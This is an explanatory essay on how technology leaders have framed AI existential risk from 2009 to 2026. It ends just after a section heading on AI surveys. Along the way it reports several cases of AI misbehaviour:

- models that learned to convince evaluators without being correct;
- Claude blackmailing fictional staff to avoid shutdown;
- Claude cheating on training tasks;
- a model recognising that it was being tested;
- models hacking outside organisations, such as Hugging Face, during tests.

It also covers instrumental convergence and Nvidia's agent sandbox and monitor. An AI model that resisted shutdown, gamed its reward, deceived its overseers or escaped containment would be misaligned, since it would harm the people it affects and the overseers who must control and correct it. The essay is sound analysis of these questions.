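# How the technology industry has framed AI safety concerns, and how its attention to them has changed

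## The concern, the companies and the terms

Advanced AI risk is the possibility that very capable artificial intelligence escapes human control or enables mass harm. The idea is decades older than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of today's leading AI developers. The British mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control from people, according to ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Technology executives have joined the discussion since about 2009. Some called the danger a fantasy, and others called it a research problem. In September 2026, the heads of several leading developers called it a reason to slow down. This section explains the argument first, because people who seem to disagree about all of it often disagree about only one step.

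### The chain of reasoning

The chain is short. AI becomes more capable than people, its goals differ from ours, and we cannot correct it.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. The abilities that matter for human control of AI are more specific, and a system could be superhuman at algebra without having any of them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts that grew out of a 2023 government summit, lists among them a system's ability to act on long plans, deceive people, recognise a test, evade oversight and copy itself onto other computers.

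An AI system has a goal, in the sense used here, if its actions reliably push towards some outcome, whether or not it is conscious. Alignment is research on making a system pursue what its developers and users intend. This is hard because developers do not write the goals in by hand. They adjust a model through training until its outputs score well, and they cannot fully predict how it will behave. Sometimes they reward the wrong thing. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often. A system can also learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

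A coin-collector with the wrong goal does no harm, because someone can switch it off and retrain it. That might not be true of more goal-directed systems. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard explanation, called instrumental convergence. A sufficiently goal-directed agent will tend to gather resources, preserve itself and resist interference, because all of these help with almost any objective. It does not have to be programmed to preserve itself, since being switched off would keep it from finishing its task. If it is also good at deception, its developers may find the fault only after they have lost the means to fix it. The extreme outcome is human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future, which people in the field call existential risk.

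The argument fails if any one of its steps is wrong. Some experts hold that AI will never develop the necessary abilities, and others that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Uuk and colleagues also distinguish alignment from control, noting that a perfectly aligned system stays controllable but that good enough safety measures might contain a misaligned one too. And people have to deploy the system where it can do damage. An agent with access to cloud computing has chances to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks. In a more gradual version of the concern, people under competitive pressure hand over one decision after another until they can no longer follow what they have delegated, even though no machine resists them.

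Uuk and colleagues graded 19 experimental studies on eight relevant properties, such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". They meant that the evidence leans towards that conclusion but has serious weaknesses, chiefly artificial test conditions; the grade is not a probability. Three of the six authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in AI development, so hostility to the concern does not explain the modest grade. The review covered only systems available up to mid-2025. Bengio and colleagues, who used evidence from before December 2025, found that the systems of that time could not cause loss of control.

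Both sets of evidence predate July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had hacked into other organisations during testing. By August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) described highly autonomous, goal-directed systems as "an imminent concern", based on some early signs. The two reviews are still a fair guide to the quality of the laboratory experiments, but they are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

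### Misuse, and the harms of today

Even an AI that follows instructions could lead to catastrophe, because a person could use it to create and spread a disease or to attack a power grid. Anthropic reported in 2025 that hackers, very likely sponsored by the Chinese state, had used its AI in an attack on about 30 companies and government agencies.

Misuse and loss of control require different work, and a remedy for one can be useless against the other. An AI system that faithfully carries out its user's intentions would do the same for a bioterrorist. To prevent misuse, companies refuse certain requests, watch for suspicious accounts and limit who can use the strongest models. To prevent loss of control, they have to study the model itself. Some dangerous abilities, such as persuasion and self-copying, are relevant to both risks, so a test for one sometimes serves the other.

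Both differ from the harms that AI products already do when they screen job applicants unfairly, leak private data or give bad medical advice. Companies usually call their work on these problems "responsible AI" and their work on losing control "alignment" or "safety", and different people do each, for practical reasons. Testers can measure existing bias in a finished hiring tool, and a law may already forbid it, so the job suits lawyers, social scientists and product reviewers who work close to a launch. Alignment researchers need access to the training process, and they study failures that may not yet have happened outside a laboratory. The same split exists outside companies. Bengio and colleagues covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects in the 2025 edition of their review, then dropped them in 2026 to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems.

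The separation makes it harder to judge a company from outside. A firm can enlarge its responsible-AI staff while neglecting alignment, or do the reverse, and describe either as a commitment to safety. The two concerns also overlap. An early version of one leading chatbot sent a user the message "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you". A product reviewer would rightly see this as an unsafe output to remove before the next release, and an alignment researcher would rightly see it as unintended behaviour from a training process that nobody fully understood.

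### Large software firms and frontier labs

A frontier lab, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, trains the most capable models. A large software firm is an established company with many products besides AI, here mainly Microsoft, Google and Meta. The difference matters because a lab's leaders have usually spent their careers on the prospect of superhuman AI, while a software firm's leaders run search engines, office programs and social networks.

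The two kinds of company are closely connected by ownership and money, though. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, Google's parent. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August 2026, in what *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) described as a major restructuring. He became the unit's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026). Hassabis therefore warns about AI as a senior officer of one of the largest software firms. Meta trains its own models, and in August 2026 it disclosed an incident like those at OpenAI and Anthropic.

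Microsoft instead invested in a lab it does not own, beginning its partnership with OpenAI in 2019. After a reorganisation in October 2025, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent of OpenAI's for-profit company, a stake worth about $135 billion (OpenAI, 2025), and OpenAI contracted to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. When the terms were loosened in April 2026, Microsoft kept its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 but lost exclusivity, and it remained a major shareholder (Microsoft, 2026). Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reported that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11 percent of the company's total and more than Xbox earned. Microsoft therefore has a direct interest in how fast OpenAI moves, regardless of what its executives think of superintelligence.

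When an executive talks about how near AGI is, they may be talking about a contract term that affects money. Under Microsoft's 2025 agreement with OpenAI, some of Microsoft's exclusive rights lasted only until OpenAI achieved AGI, and an independent panel of experts would have to verify any announcement that it had. The 2026 version made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft independent of OpenAI's technical progress.

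### What framing does

A speaker frames an issue by describing it in a way that makes a particular cause, level of urgency and remedy seem natural. Suppose an engineer warns her chief executive that an AI agent the company is about to sell might one day evade its controls.

The same warning from an engineer can lead to different responses depending on what her company calls it. If the company calls it science fiction, it attributes the concern to her imagination and sees nothing urgent, so it gives a reassuring interview and she goes back to her product. If it calls the concern an engineering fault, it looks for the cause in training or testing and has until the release date to fix it. It hires researchers, builds a better test and handles the problem itself. If it calls the concern a national emergency, it sees the cause as a race that no single company can leave and looks to governments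 for a remedy, since they can order inspections or arrange a slowdown among competitors.

Talk of emergency can also justify speed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in 2025 that humanity may lose control if AI is built too fast, and that "the authoritarian countries could win" if it is built too slowly. Pillay, in *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders*, found the second worry widespread among people who take existential risk seriously.

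A company's framing of AI safety concerns can be accurate even if the company profits from it, though the profit is a good reason to look for other evidence.

Several terms in this debate direct attention to the person making a claim. "Doomer" is a dismissive label for someone who thinks AI may cause catastrophe. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026) reported that in January 2026 Amodei distanced himself from "doomerism", which he thought had peaked in 2023 and 2024. By September he was complaining that critics used the word against his own company. "Regulatory capture" means rules that established firms have shaped so that they hinder competitors. The charge is serious because a costly safety rule can keep a small rival out of the market, but it is also convenient because whoever makes it can skip the question of whether the danger is real.

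Newer terms were in use by September 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed "pacing", which means deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. Because outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is pacing, he also proposed embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access inside an AI company. He cited the precedent of bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's own staff. "Pacing" is itself a framing. It suggests that companies should keep building with more care, which is more comfortable for a company with investors than the halt suggested by "pause".

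### Speech, belief and resources

What a company's leaders say about AI safety, what its staff believe about it and what the company spends on it can change independently. Confusing them is the most common mistake in arguments about whether the industry "takes safety seriously".

Companies can change what they say about AI safety faster than they can hire and train a research group. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the leaders of four rival developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September 2026. But these few executives did not speak for the whole industry, and four days later ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported a split over the proposal.

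Staff beliefs are harder to observe because they emerge through surveys, resignations and leaks, which over-represent people who want to speak out. Staff can also be more worried than their company's official position suggests, even when the company often talks about danger. Days before Amodei's essay, two former Anthropic safety researchers complained publicly that existential threats were getting too little attention.

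Resources change the most slowly and are the most informative. Attention to safety means the resources a company devotes to it: staff, computing power, research papers, testing time and authority over releases. Authority is easy to overlook, but a large safety team that cannot delay a launch may matter less than a small one that can. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, whom Pillay interviewed, saw a frequent "disconnect between the idealism in public statements and the hard-nosed business logic" behind decisions, and said that companies had several times made AI teams skip steps to launch before a competitor. Companies can also do more for safety than their public statements suggest. An executive who finds talk of extinction embarrassing may still fund good alignment research under a less dramatic name.

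Voluntary commitments are public safety promises that no law enforces. Most of the companies building advanced models have made some, and in 2025 twelve companies published or updated documents setting out how they would manage the risks of more capable models. Such a promise is only a statement until keeping it means giving something up, and only then does it become evidence of a company's concern. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, applied the same test to the September declarations when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

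### Turning points, 2009 to 2026

- 2009: The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading scientific society in the field, convenes a panel on AI's long-term future.
- 2015: Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat" to humanity's continued existence.
- May 2023: Altman, Hassabis and Amodei sign a statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
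- February 2025: Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, tells a summit in Paris that the biggest risk "could be missing out".
- July 2026: OpenAI and Anthropic disclose that their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests.
- 12 September 2026: Amodei calls for pacing, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk back him the same day.

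## How technology leaders described the concern

In 2014 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, began warning the public about AI, and other technology leaders have been responding to him ever since. Those who dismissed the concern used five arguments: the danger is too distant to matter, fear of it holds up useful products, the idea makes no technical sense, every new technology starts a panic, and the bigger risk is missing out. Only some of these arguments imply that AI could never be dangerous. The leaders who shared Musk's worry disagreed about how soon the danger would come and what to do about it.

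### The first warnings

When an audience member asked about AI at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology event on 24 October 2014, Musk replied that, if he had to guess, it was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat" (Live Science, *Elon Musk*, 2014). He also called for international regulation. *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (Kedmey, 2014) reports that he compared AI's inventors to the man in a story who is sure that his pentagram and holy water will control a demon. The comparison conveys overconfidence well, but it assumes that AI resembles a demon, which is the point in dispute.

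Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, sided with Musk in January 2015. Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015) quoted his view that machines would first do many jobs without being superintelligent, and would become intelligent enough to be a concern a few decades later. He couldn't understand why some people were not concerned. But he also said that he wasn't trying to "stop things or slow things down".

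Neither man explained in any detail why a machine would harm people, but Altman (2015) did in his blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*. In the post, published nearly a year before OpenAI's formal founding, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Developers give a program a "fitness function", a score that it tries to raise, and Altman had learned as a student that programs often raise it in ways nobody predicted. He added an informal version of instrumental convergence and concluded that a system could wipe people out in pursuit of some other goal without hating them, much as we don't hate the bacteria we wash off our hands.

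By this argument, a machine could be dangerous without being evil. The argument doesn't establish whether developers would ever build a system that pursues one goal so relentlessly, or whether they would notice in time.

Altman thought such machines were probably "still somewhat far away", and he found it hard to hold a strong opinion on whether they were ten years away or a hundred. He thought progress might look slow and then suddenly speed up. He called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to agree that superhuman AI would be dangerous but believe that it would never come or was definitely very far off.

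### Too distant to matter

Andrew Ng thought the danger of AI turning evil was very far off. He had built AI systems at Google and, in early 2015, was chief scientist of Baidu, the Chinese search company. He told a reporter that year, for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, that he didn't work on preventing the danger for the same reason he didn't work on "overpopulation on the planet Mars". Colonists might one day die of pollution there, he said, but nobody could do anything productive about it now. He said AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but that he didn't know.

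Ng's reasons were technical. Systems that translated between English and Chinese had processed far more text than any person could read in a lifetime but were still much worse than human translators, so he concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. In a Quora answer (*Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*), he added that almost all the value of deep learning, the method behind modern AI, came from training on examples that people had labelled, so the supply of labels limited what it could do.

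Ng's Mars comparison works only if the danger is remote and early work on it is useless. He gave evidence that the danger was remote, but in support of the second point he said little more than that he himself didn't know how to begin. There would also be plenty of warning before Mars became overpopulated, since settlers would arrive over many years, whereas Altman feared a sudden acceleration in AI.

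Ng worried about the jobs that AI would destroy, and in 2017 he argued that hype about evil AI was a way of whitewashing that problem (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017). He also thought that the fear of evil AI was already leading policymakers to spend resources on "a phantom".

### Zuckerberg against Musk

In July 2017 Musk called AI "the greatest risk we face as a civilization" and asked for swift regulation. When a viewer asked Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, about the warning during a live video that month, he said people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" were negative and "pretty irresponsible" (Lui, 2017, *Mark Zuckerberg Says Elon Musk Is Drumming Up ‘Doomsday Scenarios’*).

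He had given his reasons in a 2016 interview, which the journalist Lovely included in a collection of executives' statements on AI risk. He argued that self-driving cars would prevent accidents and AI would help doctors diagnose disease, so anyone who blocked that progress would be doing great harm. He said people had built aeroplanes first and worked on flight safety later, and that nobody would ever have built one if they had put safety first.

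Zuckerberg was right that delaying a life-saving technology leads to deaths. But Musk had asked for regulation, and a rule about systems that might escape human control need not delay a program that reads X-rays. Zuckerberg's argument is good against precautions that would delay such products, but it has no bearing on whether the warning is true. The aeroplane comparison is also incomplete, because a crash kills a limited number of people and leaves wreckage for engineers to study, while the people who fear losing control of AI fear an accident after which nobody could correct the design.

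Musk and Zuckerberg had argued about this before, when they first met, over dinner at Zuckerberg's house in Palo Alto. Lovely quotes the account in the journalist Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*. Zuckerberg and three of his AI staff told Musk that a few misguided people had warped his views. They said DeepMind's systems could raise scores in games such as Pong but were useless at anything else, and that anyone could turn the game off as easily as a car. Musk answered that AI was improving so fast that it would go from harmless to dangerous before anyone realised. Both sides could be right, because Facebook's people were describing the systems of the day and Musk was describing a trend.

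### Technically absurd

One of Zuckerberg's guests was Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, a leading prize in computer science, with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. In June 2023 LeCun, by then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the idea of a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). He had "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people, but he denied that they would therefore take over and saw that fear as "a projection of human nature on machines". He had made the same point on a podcast a few weeks earlier, saying that a machine smarter than people need not want to control them (Adhikary, 2023, *'Completely ridiculous'*). In any case, LeCun said, it would run in a data centre with an off switch, and developers who realised that a system was unsafe would simply not build it.

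Altman's argument requires only that an AI have a goal that human interference would obstruct. It doesn't require a wish to dominate, which LeCun is right to distinguish from intelligence, since clever people are often unambitious. To rule out a takeover, LeCun would have to show that training never produces resistance to human interference, and experiments have since produced some. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes a laboratory test in which his company's model Claude, after learning that it would be shut down, sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the switch. Models from the other major developers often did the same. The test shows that an off switch is less of a guarantee when the system can influence the person who controls it. Because the scenario was staged, it doesn't show that a deployed system would attempt blackmail, still less that it would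 succeed.

A cruder version of the argument is based only on what AI is made of. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in June 2023 that the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity was a "profound category error", because AI is "math – code – computers", according to AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023). He wrote that AI would no more come alive than a toaster would. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the AI chipmaker Nvidia, told a *New Yorker* writer the same year that AI was no different from a microwave oven: "I know how it works, so there's nothing there."

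Huang described AI as nothing but code, but a computer virus is also just code, and it spreads anyway. He claimed that engineers understand how these systems work, which can at least be checked, and Amodei denies it. Amodei describes training as closer to growing something than to building it, and says that researchers are only beginning to work out what the numbers inside a model do.

### Another panic

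Andreessen's better-known argument was historical. In the same essay, published on 6 June 2023 at nearly 7,000 words, he compared the "hysterical fear and paranoia" about AI to a moral panic (Guzman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*). He argued that electric light, cars, radio and the internet had all convinced some people that the world was about to end. He told an interviewer that he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the*).

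In *Existential Risk?* (2023), a letter to his readers, Ng recommended an online archive of old alarms about technology, including claims that lifts would cause brain fever and that recorded sound would harm babies. Most alarms about new technology turn out to be false, which is a fair reason to begin with doubt. But the archive can't be used to estimate how often warnings are wrong, because it leaves out the ones that came true. Ng noted that this time prominent scientists shared the fear. He said that he couldn't see how AI would cause extinction, but that he had a duty to keep an open mind and would talk to people who could.

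Andreessen acknowledged the limits of the argument too. The blog post *a16z* (2023) quotes him granting that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes, and that a panic does not prove there is nothing to fear. He therefore can't settle the matter by appealing to history, and has to rely on the claim about maths and code.

### Missing out

In an interview broadcast in April 2023, which Lovely quotes, the correspondent asked Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, about AI's downsides. Pichai answered that at some point "humanity loses control of the technology it's developing". The programme's voice-over explained this as a remark about disinformation and fake images, a much milder concern than losing control.

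By the Paris summit of February 2025, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, was predicting a "golden age of innovation" and saying that the biggest risk could be missing out. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had made a similar appeal to benefits in 2023. Pichai's comparison needs some estimate of the risks on both sides, and he gave none. If a medical discovery is delayed by a year, patients die who would have been saved, but later patients still benefit, whereas a permanent loss of control would leave no chance to benefit later. That difference can justify caution even if loss of control is unlikely, but only if the caution would reduce the risk. A badly designed rule might delay discoveries by a year without making anyone safer.

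Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Pillay that she found this kind of optimism inconsistent. She said some leaders expect AI to be brilliant enough to find solutions nobody has thought of, but not to get round the controls people have thought of. An optimist could reply that a system for designing drugs can be brilliant at chemistry even if it has no computer security skills. This reply is good for specialised tools but weak for the general systems that Google and its rivals are trying to build.

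### "Not yet" and "never"

LeCun said in a single talk that machines would outsmart people only after many years and wouldn't take over even then. The first claim, "not yet," is a forecast about capability, so faster progress than expected can refute it. The second, "never," is about how AI will behave, or people's ability to contain it, however capable it becomes. If machines outsmart people next year, LeCun will have been wrong about the timing but could still be right that they won't take over.

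Several of the predictions behind "not yet" have failed:

- **Labelled data.** Ng expected the supply of labels to limit AI. Developers got round this by training models on enormous quantities of ordinary text. He had mentioned unlabelled data as a promising route, but said that nobody could predict a breakthrough.
- **Narrow systems.** The Facebook team told Musk that DeepMind's programs were useless outside their games. By January 2026, according to Amodei, some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing almost all their coding to AI, and the same sort of model was making progress on unsolved mathematics. Three years earlier, he wrote, AI could barely write a line of code.
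- **The limits of language.** LeCun argued in 2023 that systems trained on language lacked something fundamental, as Citi Newsroom reported. They could pass the bar exam but couldn't learn to load a dishwasher, so they had not reached even a dog's intelligence. He may still have a point about dishwashers. But OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in 2026 without needing to load one, and Amodei points out that a system with no body can take over existing robots, or pay people to act for it.

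Zuckerberg made a more careful claim, which held up. He said in April 2024 that nothing anyone was working on "in the next year" came close to existential risk, and the review by Bengio and colleagues found that even the systems of late 2025 could not cause loss of control. Some leaders who were worried about AI expected the danger too late. In 2015, Gates expected a few decades to pass between machines that do many jobs and machines worth worrying about, but by August 2026 the Singapore Consensus was calling highly autonomous systems an imminent concern.

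None of this disproves the claim of "never". Progress in coding and mathematics shows that AI can acquire abilities that sceptics thought were remote, but it is weak evidence of how the systems will use them. Evidence about behaviour, such as the blackmail experiment and the Hugging Face hack, is more direct.

### When a true warning comes too early

The sceptics' best reply is that people can't work out how to make a technology safe before it exists, even if the danger is real. In the 2023 talk LeCun asked his audience to imagine someone in 1930 wanting to know how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. Engineers later made turbojets extremely reliable, but they needed an engine to test. Ng made the same argument when he said he didn't know how to work productively on evil AI.

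Amodei, who shares the concern about AI safety, thinks early warnings weakened later ones. In his account, some of the least sensible voices dominated the debate in 2023 and 2024, using the language of religion and science fiction and calling for extreme action that the evidence didn't support. A backlash followed, and by 2026, when he thought real danger was considerably closer, the subject was unfashionable in politics.

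Whether it is too early to prepare for dangerous AI depends on how far away the danger is and how long the preparation takes. If reliable methods of control take twenty years to develop, someone who thinks dangerous AI is three centuries away can safely wait. Someone who is unsure whether it is ten years away or a hundred, as Altman was in 2015, should start at once, because if the answer is ten they are already late. If the methods take only two years and need a working system to practise on, Altman should wait too. Ng's reply was therefore reasonable given his timetable, but the timetable was its weak part.

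The objection that it is too early to work on AI safety also gets weaker with time. Researchers had no general-purpose AI agents to study in 2015, but in 2026 they have plenty. There may be other arguments against working on the problem now, but people can no longer argue that the technology doesn't exist.

### Amodei's essay of January 2026

On 26 January 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay (Kahn, 2026). It was the most detailed account of the danger from AI that the head of a frontier lab had given by then. Amodei asks the reader to imagine that in about 2027 a new country appears with 50 million inhabitants, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and thinking at least ten times as fast as other people. A national security adviser would want to know whether they had hostile aims of their own, whether terrorists could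 hire them and whether a dictator or a company could use them to seize power. The adviser would also worry about mass unemployment and the side effects of so much change at once.

Amodei thinks AI models could develop hostile aims, but that this isn't inevitable. He rejects what he understands to be LeCun's view, that models have no more source for such impulses than a robot vacuum cleaner does. He also disagrees with people who believe instrumental convergence will lead any sufficiently capable model to seek power. He thinks they have mistaken a vague argument about incentives for a proof. The argument depends on a model pursuing one goal single-mindedly, but Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up a range of humanlike personalities from the text they learn from.

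This is only partly reassuring, because a personality can go wrong in more ways than a goal can. A model might pick up rebellion from science fiction, or decide that it is in a video game and has to defeat the other players. In one experiment, Anthropic told Claude not to cheat and then trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, decided that it must be a "bad person", and began to behave destructively in other ways. The researchers solved the problem by instead telling Claude that it should cheat because this would help them understand the training tasks. Claude then stopped thinking of itself as bad.

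Amodei concludes that misalignment is a real risk "with a measurable probability", though not inevitable or even probable from first principles. His argument assumes only that AI systems are intelligent, persistent and hard to control, and that some small fraction of them turn out destructive. This makes it stronger than Altman's, because it doesn't depend on a system relentlessly pursuing one goal. But nobody has measured the probability of misalignment, and Amodei doesn't try to. In October 2023 he had put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, from misuse and conflict as well as from AI itself, at 10 to 25 percent. When an interviewer asked for his current figure in November 2024, he said he had never liked the term for it.

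He also responds to critics who say that experiments like these entrap the model, arguing that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed. Others hope that many AI systems will keep one another in check, but he answers that companies train them in much the same way, so they could all fail together. He adds that testing before release may be unreliable, since one of Anthropic's own models had recognised that it was in a test.

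The remedies Amodei proposed were modest compared with the danger he described. He wanted better training of models' character, research into their inner workings, public disclosure of problems, and laws requiring openness from the largest developers. He favored stricter rules if stronger evidence appeared. He called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" because rival companies and authoritarian states would continue, and he preferred to deny those states advanced chips. Less than eight months later, he called for pacing.

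### "Doomer"

Amodei's essay also attacks "doomerism", even though people had often used the word about him. "Doomer" was online slang for a pessimist before it had much to do with AI. When Gates voiced concern about AI in January 2015, Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) mocked him with other words, welcoming him to "the A.I. panic of 2015" and to a team of "robo-phobics". By June 2023 "doomer" had reached the business press. Fortune (2023) used it for the "myths" that Andreessen was attacking, and described his complaint that a "thought police" was holding AI back.

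Critics of the industry found the word useful too. In his letter that month, Ng cited an article in *The Atlantic* that called AI doomerism "a decoy". Its complaint was that regulators who worry about extinction have less time for data privacy and antitrust, where new rules would cost technology companies money. Andreessen thought doomers would bring regulation down on the industry, while these critics thought the opposite, that doomers were helping it escape regulation. Both found it convenient to discuss the people who were worried instead of their argument.

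*The New York Times* called Anthropic the "White-Hot Center of AI Doomerism". Lovely reads Amodei's optimistic essay of October 2024, *Machines of Loving Grace*, as partly an attempt to shake off that reputation. In January 2026 Amodei defined doomerism as the belief that doom is inevitable and, more broadly, as a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about AI risk. Few of the best-known people who worry about AI think doom is inevitable. Musk, for example, put the chance of annihilation at 20 percent in 2025. Zvi, a blogger who writes about AI, objected in a mostly favourable review, *On The Adolescence of Technology*, that Amodei was being falsely even-handed and was attacking the people who spoke most plainly.

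By September 2026, President Trump was also dismissing the concern. He wrote that AI "taking over the World" and "destroying Humanity" was a hoax, and he telephoned Huang during a presentation to say much the same, according to Hong (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*. David Sacks, the former Trump official, instead alleged regulatory capture. The word "hoax" goes further than "doomer" because it implies deliberate deception, whereas a doomer is usually sincere, even if foolish.

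### Jensen Huang's position

Huang became the most prominent opponent of the warnings in 2026. He expects AI to become more capable but thinks that people will keep it under control. According to the 2023 *New Yorker* profile, he told an audience that machines would be able to reason in two or three years. In July 2026 he called the idea that AI would end humanity "complete nonsense", and in early September he said that governments should regulate "actual and pragmatic harm" and leave "hypothetical, theoretical harm" alone. He pointed out that cars had become safer as they developed. This argument has the same gap as Zuckerberg's comparison with aeroplanes.

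After several leading developers called for a slower pace that month, Huang gave several interviews. He told CBS News that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030. The date came from an Anthropic whistleblower who, Martindale (2026) reported in *AI leaders clash over safety fears*, had said AI could "kill us all" by then. On a podcast with the journalist Ezra Klein, Huang said that Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI causes societal collapse was "not grounded on science" and that the doomers' track record was "literally horrible". Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, noted that Hinton himself had called such figures a "wild guess".

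Huang is right about the number, but his own estimate of zero is a stronger claim, and he offered no better evidence for it. The point about track records is weaker than it sounds, because anyone able to check a forecast of human extinction will find that it hasn't come true. The smaller predictions made by people worried about AI are a better test. These people said that AI systems would deceive their developers, resist being switched off and escape the environments meant to contain them. Models have now done the first two in experiments and the third for real.

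Huang also argued that the predictions themselves do harm, for instance by frightening young people out of going to college, though they could do this and still be accurate. He called the leaders who made them "irresponsible", as Zuckerberg had called Musk, and suspected they had "ulterior reasons".

He calls safety "paramount", and told CBS News that companies should go as fast as they can, "but not faster than we should". Few of the people calling for a slowdown would disagree with that, but they disagree with him about how fast is too fast.

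On 28 September Nvidia released software and hardware to keep AI agents from going rogue. OpenShell confines an agent to an isolated environment and restricts its access to files, networks and passwords. Sentry monitors the agent from outside, on separate Nvidia processors, and Nvidia says it can stop an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its boundary. A company vice-president said the system could have prevented the Hugging Face hack if the labs had been using it in their tests. In effect, Nvidia treats an escaping agent as an engineering fault and sells a fix for it. That may well be right for the agents of 2026, but the people Huang calls alarmists are worried about a later system that is better than Nvidia's engineers at finding holes in Sentry.

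## Was the concern a fringe view or a mainstream one?

Many AI researchers have shared the concern, although the word "doomer" suggests that the people who hold it are few and odd. In surveys from 2022, 2023 and 2024, most respondents were optimistic about AI, yet between 38 percent and just over half gave it at least a 10 percent chance of ending in something as bad as human extinction. Far fewer named extinction as their main worry. The field's leaders had been more dismissive in 2009.

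### The 2009 panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Sebastian Thrun, a pioneer of self-driving cars, and Andrew Ng. According to AAAI's *Report from the Panel Chairs*, the panel's task was to address the "myths and potential realities" behind people's anxieties.

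The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, enjoyed the symbolism but said the situations were very different. The biologists had met during a moratorium on their research after a sudden advance, whereas AI scientists openly called their field's progress somewhat disappointing.

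One of the panel's three subgroups considered loss of control and an "intelligence explosion", in which computers begin designing computers more intelligent than themselves. The chairs, Horvitz and Selman, reported "overall skepticism" about both. The members still wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems. The subgroup also suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes", even though some members wanted technical work on how likely an intelligence explosion was. The chairs did not estimate that likelihood or say how many members disagreed.

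The panel was willing to prepare for harms that hadn't happened yet. Another subgroup imagined criminals and hostile governments building malware that could learn and reason, and recommended research on defences before anyone had seen a case. The panel found malware more believable than loss of control, but it did not generally share Ng's later view that nobody can work productively on a distant danger.

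In a later talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and that the panel had found them too alarmist. Five years after the panel, he saw that "a good fraction" of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had finally started to work. Horvitz (2014) explained in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* that the study, a much longer project on AI's effects, grew out of the panel. So in 2009 the field's leaders mostly doubted that people would lose control of AI, but they didn't dismiss it as a subject for study.

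### The AI Impacts surveys

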